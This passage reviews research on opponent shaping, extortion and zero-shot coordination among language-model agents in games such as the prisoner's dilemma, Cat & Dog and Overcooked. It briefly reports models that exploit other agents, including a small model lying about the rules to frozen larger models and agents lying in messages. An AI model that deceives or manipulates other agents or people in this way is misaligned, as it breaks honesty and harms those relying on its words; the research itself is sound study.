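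The published scores imply that the opponent hardly ever defects. In each round, the two players' points add up to 6 when both cooperate, 4 when one defects and 2 when both defect. Average scores of 3.96 for the shaper and 0.10 for the opponent are possible only if the opponent defects in less than 1% of rounds, most likely about 0.25%. Each of the opponent's updates uses 100 rounds, so many updates would include no defection by the opponent.

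Even the defections that occur have little effect on average. In a basic policy gradient with two moves, the expected update towards the better move is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of cooperating. This product falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.0025 at p = 0.9975, which makes the update a hundred times weaker.

The slow pace of the last phase probably matters as well. If the shaper suddenly stopped cooperating, the opponent's returns would fall below what its value function predicted, so its cooperative moves would get negative advantages and it would start to defect. When the decline is gradual, the value function can adjust to the lower returns, and cooperative moves aren't penalized in this way.

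This account fits the three phases, but the study didn't test it directly, although another of its experiments offers some support. When the prompt listed the two moves in reverse order, both players began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and in some runs their policies then stayed the same. The researchers had to add a temporary bonus for varied play before the shaper could learn to exploit its opponent. The KL penalty is less likely to explain the opponent's persistence, because the naive learners in the baseline had the same penalty and learned to defect.

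All the scores come from games played after training, when neither player was still learning. They were nearly identical in games of 20, 50 and 100 rounds, so the exploitation doesn't depend on the length of the game. They don't show how long the exploitation would last if the opponent kept learning. An opponent that defected at random 5% of the time would have about five defections to learn from in each update, which might be enough for it to stop being exploited. Another test would be to freeze the shaper and train a new agent against it, as Piche and colleagues did with their own agents.

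### What the running count contributes

The shaper has a record of past outcomes that its opponent lacks, and this alone might explain why it wins. To test that possibility, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two naive learners and gave one of them a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode.

The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players still ended with 1.00, or in matching pennies. In Chicken, the informed player averaged 2.60 and the other 1.38, but this lead may not have come from the count, because the informed player already tended to go straight against a swerving opponent before any training. When the researchers changed the opponent's action labels so that it started out going straight more often, the informed player lost every time, 1.00 to 3.00. ShapeLLM won against an opponent with the same labels.

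A count within one episode is therefore not enough. The shaper also remembers earlier episodes, maximises its reward over the whole trial and uses different training settings, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's. According to the summary of the conference version, shaping failed when the researchers removed the memory of earlier episodes, which suggests that this memory is necessary. A naive learner with the shaper's slow learning rate would be another useful control, because a player that changes slowly gives a faster one time to adapt to it.

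### Steering a player that adapts within the game

A frozen model does not update its weights, so a shaper can only influence how it adapts in context. Weis and colleagues studied this kind of shaping in recurrent networks with 128 hidden units. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

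The agents play some games against each other and some against fixed strategies, and they have to work out who they are facing from the moves alone. Each fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating.

Weis and colleagues trained the agents with either A2C, an ordinary policy-gradient method, or predictive policy improvement (PPI), which resembles how a language model works. A PPI agent's network first learns to predict the next move, observation and reward from 200,000 games between random strategies. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead. It then multiplies each move's predicted probability by exp(βQ), where Q is the move's average simulated return, so the network serves as a prior over actions. The agent later retrains the network on the games it has played.

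The researchers took the route to cooperation apart by testing each step separately.

The agent first trained only against the random strategies. Most of these reward defection, but some reciprocate enough to make cooperation the better choice. In a simplified version, where a strategy reacts only to the agent's last move, about one in eight would do so. Always cooperating therefore loses a lot, but always defecting also misses some gains. The agent learned to identify its partner during the game and then play close to the best response.

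This skill made it vulnerable to extortion. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of it, made cooperation just attractive enough that the copy cooperated on unfair terms.

The new PPI agent earned about 0.9 points per round this way, slightly less than from mutual cooperation but far more than the zero from mutual defection. The new A2C agent earned about 1.25 against its own frozen victim. Weis and colleagues note that its play was irregular and may have exploited that particular network in a complex way, so the PPI result is the better example of extortion.

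When two extortioners trained together, each cooperated more as the game went on, and weight updates then reinforced this change until the PPI agents cooperated. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later collapsed into mutual defection. The researchers attribute this collapse to unstable training.

Agents trained on the full mix of partners also learned to cooperate, and they went through a similar sequence. Partway through training, games between two learning agents still began with attempts at extortion and later became more cooperative. The agents mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate.

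The agents ended up defecting if they played only each other or knew whom they were facing. Agents that played only each other had no reason to learn to adapt to different partners. For PPI, the test in which agents played only each other also replaced the initial training games with random moves, which could also explain the defection. But the A2C agents had no such initial training and defected too, so the lack of varied partners is the more likely cause.

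At the start of each game, agents that knew their partner's identity received the five probabilities of the partner's fixed strategy, or a string of zeros if the partner was another learning agent. This label lets an agent keep a separate policy for other learning agents, so it never carries the habit of testing and adapting into those games. The two changes therefore have much the same effect on games between learners.

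### Do language models give in to extortion?

Weis and colleagues expect their result to extend to language models, which adapt in context from the start. But the mechanism requires a particular kind of adaptation, in which the model detects that its own cooperation makes the other player cooperate more and cooperates for that reason.

A player that reciprocates can be hard to extort. Neither tit-for-tat nor the extortion strategy with a factor of 2 described earlier ever cooperates after both players have defected. When the two play each other, they sooner or later both defect, and they keep defecting for the rest of the game. The extortioner then gets only the payoff of mutual defection. A model that plays almost like tit-for-tat, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Affonso's experiment, would probably be hard to extort too.

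Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, came closest to a direct test. They had five open models play the prisoner's dilemma against four fixed strategies, two extortionate and two generous. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each strategy.

Two of the three reasoning models cooperated much more often with the generous strategies than with the extortionate ones. The difference was 53 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 33 for a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, but only 2 for Olmo 3 7B. Against the extortionate strategies, the reasoning models mostly ended up close to mutual defection, so the extortioner gained little.

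The two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, hardly distinguished between the strategies. Llama was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the opponent had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. An opponent can easily exploit such a player just by defecting, without any need for extortion.

Qwen's written reasoning suggests why extortion failed. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Qwen assumed that its opponent would cooperate with some probability p. Cooperating would then earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, so Qwen chose to defect because defecting always earns more. This is correct for a single round. But within a single game of many rounds, Qwen was reasoning like a naive learner, treating p as fixed even though the opponent's next move depended on what Qwen did.

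Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. With the reminder, the gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones rose from 53 to 80 points. The model became much more cooperative with generous partners, but its cooperation with extortioners still collapsed quickly. Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner that never changes usually lowers a player's score, but it can be sensible if the extortioner is still learning, because a refusal teaches it that its terms are too harsh. The strategies in this experiment could not learn, so the refusals brought no such benefit.

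Theory also gives reasons to expect language models to respond better in the long run. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) considers models that update their beliefs about an opponent from its moves and respond to a strategy sampled from those beliefs. It proves that, under certain assumptions, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. It also argues that an agent that only predicts the next move and responds to it round by round should not be expected to reach the cooperative equilibria of repeated games. Qwen made this round-by-round kind of calculation. The theorem also allows agents to settle on mutual defection, since that is an equilibrium too.

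Language models follow changes in an opponent's behaviour. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that they detected when one fixed strategy replaced another in the middle of a prisoner's dilemma. In-context shaping requires this ability, but a model can track an opponent's moves closely without accounting for its own influence on them.

A harness can make the search for a best response explicit. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a second language model reads the record of earlier negotiations and imitates the opponent. The negotiating model proposes several replies, simulates the imitated opponent's reaction to each, and picks the most promising one, all without weight updates. The second model imitates the opponent's average behaviour so far, and when its predictions are uncertain, they tend to favour the negotiator.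 An opponent who knew this might build up a misleading record in early negotiations and profit from it later. The paper aims at better adaptation and doesn't set out to test such an attack.

### MAGE: training a language model to adapt

Language models that don't respond well enough to their partners can be trained to do so. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on runs of three games against the same opponent. After each game, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. These reflections stay in its prompt for the following games, so it adapts in context. Weight updates during training make it better at adapting this way.

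The reward for each game is its improvement on the previous one. If the results of the three games are R₁, R₂ and R₃, the rewards add up to

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

It can therefore be worth losing the first game if the agent learns something that helps it win the last. In practice, the first result still matters, because a discount factor of 0.6 between games gives later games less weight.

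The opponents were fixed strategies, and the model wasn't told which one it was playing. In tic-tac-toe they included a search program, players that favoured certain patterns and random players. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the opponents ranged from cautious to aggressive. The table gives success rates in the last game of a run, and its tic-tac-toe opponent is MCTS-100, a version of the search program.

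| Method | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no reflections | 3.9% | 64.8% |
| No training, with reflections | 24.2% | 64.8% |
| Training on single games | 41.4% | 65.6% |
| Training on runs, every game's result rewarded | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| MAGE | 67.2% | 65.6% |

The poker results provide almost no evidence about adaptation, because an untrained model already comes within a point of the theoretical maximum Yang and colleagues give. In tic-tac-toe, training on runs of games clearly helped, but MAGE's lead over the older method in the row above is less certain. All the percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test runs for each, and with that many runs a seven-point gap could easily arise by chance.

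MAGE also faced MCTS-1000, a stronger search program that it had not met in training and that is nearly impossible to beat. The reported draw rate rose from 81.2% in the first game to 100% in the last, but this may not be evidence of rapid adaptation, because Yang and colleagues define their main measure as the chance of succeeding at least once in the first k games. If the draw rates follow this definition, an agent that drew each game with a probability of 81.2% and never adapted would reach 99.3% after three games.

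The variety of opponents in training affected the results somewhat, as it did in the experiments of Weis and colleagues. A model trained against a single opponent did slightly better than MAGE against MCTS-100 but took longer to reach 100% success against MCTS-1000. When the training pool contained too many simpler players, success against MCTS-100 fell from 67.2% to 57.8%.

MAGE thus covers only the first step in the chain of Weis and colleagues, in which varied partners teach an agent to adapt within a run of games. Its opponents never learn, and in tic-tac-toe and poker one player's gain is the other's loss, so extortion cannot turn into cooperation. The missing experiment would train a language model in the same way on the prisoner's dilemma, freeze it and train a second model against it. If the second model learned to extort the first, two such models could then train together.

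Piche and colleagues trained a small model that exploited larger frozen ones, partly by lying about the rules. Such lies work only if the victim believes them. Extortion works on a victim that understands its situation correctly and responds to it well, so better reasoning may protect a model against lies but expose it to extortion.

### Beliefs and written instructions

Opponent shaping can also target beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) assumes that the other agent updates its beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule and calculates how the shaper's actions will change those beliefs over several steps, whereas LOLA calculates how actions change the opponent's weights. Depending on the rewards, the shaper may encourage cooperation, hide its intentions or confuse the other agent. The method improved play in controlled games with mixed motives, but in more complex games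 with hidden roles it was sensitive to errors in the estimated returns. Applying it to a language model would be even harder, because nobody has an exact formula for how such a model's beliefs change as it reads.

A co-player can also learn by rewriting its own instructions, which leaves its weights unchanged but affects more than the current conversation. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) studies such agents. A good revision can look like a failure if the opponents have improved in the meantime, so the proposed method, OASE, compares the old and new instructions by testing both against the same stored versions of the opponents.

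This makes the comparison fairer, but stored opponents cannot react to the revision as live ones would. So the agent still judges its instructions as if the other players were fixed, much as a naive learner judges its moves. A shaper could try to exploit this by playing in a way that favours certain revisions. If the shaper succeeded, the effect would last into later conversations, as with weight updates, but the agent's owner could read the new instructions and delete them.

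## Assumptions about starting points, labels, copies and language

Researchers developed most of multi-agent learning, including opponent shaping, using agents with no prior knowledge. They could assume that these agents start with no strategy, attach no meaning to the names of actions, choose independently of each other and share no language. Each of these assumptions can fail for a pretrained policy, which affects the theory and the design of experiments.

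### Agents that begin with a strategy

Random weights usually give two actions roughly even probabilities, whatever happened in earlier rounds. This is a convenient starting point, because any strategy that appears later must come from the environment and the learning rule. It also affects what an agent learns first. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always defects against a random partner averages 25 points over ten rounds, while one that always cooperates averages 15.

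A pretrained partner may already reciprocate, or it may cooperate or defect regardless of what the agent does. As an illustration (not a model of any experiment), suppose that with probability c the partner always cooperates, with probability q it plays tit-for-tat, and with probability d it always defects. The table gives the agent's total over ten rounds.

| Agent's policy | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
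|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40 | 13 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |

Compared with constant defection, tit-for-tat loses 10 points against a cooperator, gains 17 against another tit-for-tat player and loses 1 against a defector. It therefore earns more on average only when

17q > 10c + d

If (c, q, d) is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the left side is 5.1 and the right side is 6.1, so defection earns more than tit-for-tat, 28.9 points to 27.9. If (c, q, d) is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), tit-for-tat earns more, 27.9 points to 20.8. But a researcher who always cooperated with both groups of partners would see no difference between them, because nine out of ten partners in each group would cooperate in every round. A model's cooperation rate is therefore a poor guide to what its partners will learn.

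An agent can do better than both policies by finding out which kind of partner it has. It defects in round 1. If the partner also defects, the partner must be a constant defector, so the agent keeps defecting. Otherwise the agent cooperates in round 2 and sees whether the partner retaliates. If the partner does, the agent cooperates from then on, and if not, it defects. This strategy earns 32.8 points with the first set of probabilities and 29.5 with the second. The agents of Weis and colleagues learned a similar skill by playing varied partners.

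Real models differ in this way. In Affonso's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered defection with defection, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly distinguished between partners. Experimenters who train such models need to measure how each one responds to cooperation and to defection before training starts. But the starting point doesn't determine the outcome. In Piche and colleagues' work, small models drifted from partial cooperation to greedy play.

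### Action names that carry meaning

In game theory, renaming the moves doesn't change the game, and a network trained from scratch never reads their names. But a language model reads the names, and their meanings can strongly affect its choices, as the bandit experiments with misleading field names showed.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect in the prisoner's dilemma by changing the prompt in stages. Copies of each of four models played each other. The larger models cooperated in nearly every round when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Removing a hint about the equilibrium, describing the task neutrally and rescaling the payoffs made no difference. When the moves were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to a noisy mixture of the two. Each condition had only a few runs, but the change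 from almost 100% cooperation to a mixture is large.

The wording of the labels can't explain all cooperation by language models, because Affonso found strong reciprocity in several models even with neutral labels. But because the usual labels can influence a model's choice, cooperation under them is weak evidence that the model is responding to the payoffs.

The story around a game also affects how models play it. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) described four games in two ways, as business and as sharing with friends. Across three models, the friendly description raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points with the payoffs unchanged. The paper reconstructed this estimate from previously published rates, with a 30% reduction for caution, so new experiments would be more convincing.

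Calling the moves A and B doesn't make them neutral either. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reran repeated games with the letters swapped and found that a bias in choosing actions followed the letter, not its position in the prompt. The models' inferences about their opponents were stable when the labels changed, so a model can infer the same things about its opponent under two sets of labels and still play differently. Shuffling the letters between games, as Mao and Perrault did with their menus, prevents such a bias from favouring one move overall.

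Garcia Segura and colleagues even used labels as a tool, choosing them to vary how often ShapeLLM's opponent cooperated at the start.

Labels also affect games in which players share the same interests. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5, or she can signal without losing points by leaving a light off or turning it on. She can also end the game, which earns the pair 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns them 0.5.

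If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability p, guessing earns 20p − 10 on average. Signalling is better than removing the wall only when p is above 0.75. Two strangers have no agreement about what the light means, so they should remove the wall.

Replacing "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light" didn't change the payoffs, but the GPT models then removed the wall more often, and Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B removed it less often. Translating the game into German, which also left the payoffs unchanged, made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game early.

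### Partners that are copies

Blank-slate agents usually start from different random weights and choose separately. Nash equilibrium also treats players' choices as independent. But many agents running on one language model may all make the same choice for the same reason.

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), sixteen copies of GPT-OSS-120B searched a 101-by-101 grid for high payoffs, which ranged from 0 to 100. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked a point and then saw the results of three neighbours in a network. Over 480 games, 7,677 of the agents' 7,680 first choices were the exact centre of the grid.

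The centre is a reasonable first guess for one agent, but when all sixteen choose it, the group learns the value of only one point. He and colleagues added a sentence telling the agents to choose their first point at random, which raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.44 points. Changing the shape of the network made a difference of less than 3 points. With the added sentence, groups found a payoff of at least 99 in 62–76% of games, depending on the difficulty of the landscape, compared with 25–54% without it.

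The prompt described the agents as part of a network, so they could have considered where the others would start. The researchers suggest that the model didn't do this, but they note that a preference for the middle of a grid would produce the same result. They also tested only one model with one basic prompt.

#### Can similarity justify cooperation?

Choosing alike could help copies of an agent in the prisoner's dilemma. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an agent that plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none. If both copies are certain to make the same choice, they can only get 2 points each or 1 point each. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's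 choice will therefore cooperate.

This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects matter, and one player's move does not cause the other's. Defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does, so a causal reasoner defects.

The evidential argument also works when the agent is unsure whether its partner is a copy. Let s be the probability that it is. Cooperating instead of defecting gains 1 point if the partner is a copy and loses 1 if the partner chooses independently, so the average gain is

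s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

and cooperation is better when s is above one half. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation gains 2 points against a copy and loses 1 otherwise, so the threshold falls to one third.

Meulemans and colleagues show how two identical agents could come to believe that they are alike. The agents play many rounds but care only about the current one, so they have no reason to reciprocate. Each begins with a probability α that the other is a copy. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the agent's prior beliefs would have defected in every round so far. A history of mutual defection then has probability m if the players are copies and m² if they are independent. Bayes' rule gives

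s = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

which exceeds one half when α > m/(1 + m).

Suppose α is 0.3. Before the first round, m is 1 and s is 0.3, so both agents defect. Each round of identical moves is evidence that they are copies. When m falls to 0.4, s reaches 0.52, and both agents cooperate from then on. But if policies that always defect make up half of the prior, m never falls below 0.5, s never rises above 0.46, and the agents defect forever. The outcome therefore depends on what the agents believed at the start. The paper argues that α should be large because a world with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents.

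Language models have some of the features this theory requires. Many agents share a base model, and a language model can predict both its own actions and its observations. The proof also requires the agent to assign some probability to the true situation, including how the agent itself makes decisions. Nobody has shown that current models have such beliefs.

Sampling weakens the link between copies. Two copies that each cooperate with probability 0.5, sampled independently, make the same choice only half the time. Their moves within a round are then uncorrelated, so ordinary policy gradients capture no link between them. This may help explain why, in experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, two naive learners learned to defect even though both started from Gemma 2 2B.

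There is some evidence that information about similarity affects what models do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes experiments in which two agents received a score showing how similarly they had behaved on a set of test problems. Agents that typically defected without a score cooperated more as the score rose. They may have reasoned that a similar partner would make the same choice, or they may have taken "similar" as a cue to be friendly, like the story about sharing with friends.

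Believing that a partner is similar can also do harm, as it did in Cat & Dog. When Hayler and colleagues told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself, GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. The model behaved as if it shared a convention with its copy, but it had no consistent convention to share. Two copies in the prisoner's dilemma only have to make the same choice, but in Cat & Dog they need a signal that varies with the animal and a matching way to read it, and in the grid search they need to make different choices.

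### Strangers who share a language

In zero-shot coordination, developers build agents separately and then pair them without joint training or a chance to agree on a plan. Researchers studied this problem because agents trained by self-play often do very well with copies of themselves and badly with anyone else. In Cat & Dog, one training run might settle on "light on means cat" and another on "light on means dog". Each agent earns 10 points with its own copy, but together they lose 10 every time. The usual measure is therefore cross-play, the score that agents from separate training runs get when paired.

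The older work assumed that the agents shared no code or conventions, although their developers could agree on a general learning rule. One such rule, other-play, makes an agent ignore differences between interchangeable conventions, so it learns to choose a safe option such as removing the wall.

Pretrained agents share much more, including languages, alphabetical order and familiar symbols. They can also send each other messages, though the agents in Trust-and-Split lied in theirs when the other player was frozen.

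Shared associations help models coordinate when they all favour the same choice. In one small game, Hayler and colleagues had models write programs that signalled one of two letters with one of two numbers. Nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, so they coordinated almost perfectly, whereas older algorithms got only a safer, lower reward. But an association can also favour a different choice from the one with the highest payoff. In another game, the players had to choose the same lever. One lever had a slightly higher payoff, and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

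In Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro always used "light on" to mean a cat and did well when paired with a copy of itself, but GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean a dog. Each described its own reading as the natural one. The models tested on the game averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed, but two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe strategy. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

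A short written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions made the models remove the wall consistently. It also reduced failures in several other games, but it made agents too cautious in games where they could have established a convention by playing together.

#### Programs that work with unfamiliar partners

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues got much better results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026). They gave newer models up to two hours to write a program that would play well with unfamiliar partners. A model could test its program only against itself, and it never saw the programs from other runs. Each run had a differently worded prompt. The finished programs played without the language model.

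The next table shows scores in three layouts of Overcooked V2, a version of Overcooked designed to test coordination. It compares networks trained from scratch by self-play with programs written by Claude Fable 5.1.

| Layout | Self-play network, with itself | Self-play network, with another run | Fable program, with itself | Fable program, with another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 200 | 196 |
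| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 134 | 134 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 174 | 172 |

The last layout requires players to establish a convention during the game, so the programs must have adapted to their partners to some extent. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. Those by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra formed the best pair of different models, and all pairs of the four main models scored higher than the best older method did when its separate runs were paired with each other.

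Memorised solutions are unlikely to be the main reason the programs did well. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard layouts, yet its programs beat all the older methods compared in the main test, and programs for two newly designed layouts also worked well together. But two runs of one model aren't fully independent partners, because they share everything the model learned in pretraining. Pairing programs from different companies' models is a better test, although those models probably learned from much of the same text.

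Better models alone can't explain the contrast with the failures in simple games, because Hayler and colleagues had their models write a program in one attempt, whereas Chirra and colleagues let theirs test and revise their programs. Further tests suggested that revision was essential for consistently high cross-play scores, though weaker models also did worse under the same conditions.

Strangers can also coordinate by agreeing to follow a written set of conventions, as people do in the card game Hanabi. Paired with a bot that follows conventions used by human players, Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 out of 25 without written conventions and 20.25 with them. The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, and a leading older method scored 5.19 with the same bot.

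The programs were weaker than specialised networks when playing with their own copies, probably because rules that keep track of a long game are hard to write. The remedy was to train a network by self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same moves as the program. The combined agent scored about 24 with itself and almost 22 with the bot. Tests with people would show whether these good results with simulated partners carry over.

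A small model can also adapt to an unfamiliar partner during play. In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, Jing, Li and colleagues used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters in the original Overcooked. One model predicts the partner's next action from examples of its past behaviour, and another predicts what will happen in the kitchen. The agent uses both to simulate possible futures and picks the action with the best average result. It had no training on the game, but it generally did better than agents trained with large groups of partners.

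### Changing partners and conflicting rewards

Other assumptions of multi-agent learning still hold. Partners that change their policies make the environment non-stationary, which is why Jing and colleagues model the partner separately. Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers usually start from the pretrained model and then train it on rewards from past play, which may no longer be a good guide once the other agents have learned.

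A frozen partner is easier to deal with because an agent with enough memory can learn the fixed rule that maps the partner's prompt to its moves. Affonso's comparison of successive models suggests that this rule can still change abruptly if the developer replaces the model.

Rewards can also conflict in teams with a common goal. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which everyone benefits from a shared reward but each agent's effort reduces its own reward. Suppose two agents each receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and working subtracts 0.4 points from an agent's reward. Training can end with one agent working and receiving 0.6 while the other idles and receives 1. Neither would gain by switching on its own. But if two agents that learned to idle in different training runs are paired, both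 receive nothing.

Qu and colleagues found that ordinary training often produced such free-riding, which made the agents unreliable with new partners. They instead trained each agent as if its partner might behave somewhat worse than expected. This gives a free-riding agent a reason to work, because it would lose its reward if its partner stopped. Agents trained this way cooperated better with unfamiliar partners in several games, and a small experiment with language models gave similar results.

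This remedy works because effort is most valuable when the partner does nothing. It does not help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that prepares for a worse partner still defects, so the shaping methods compared earlier are still needed.
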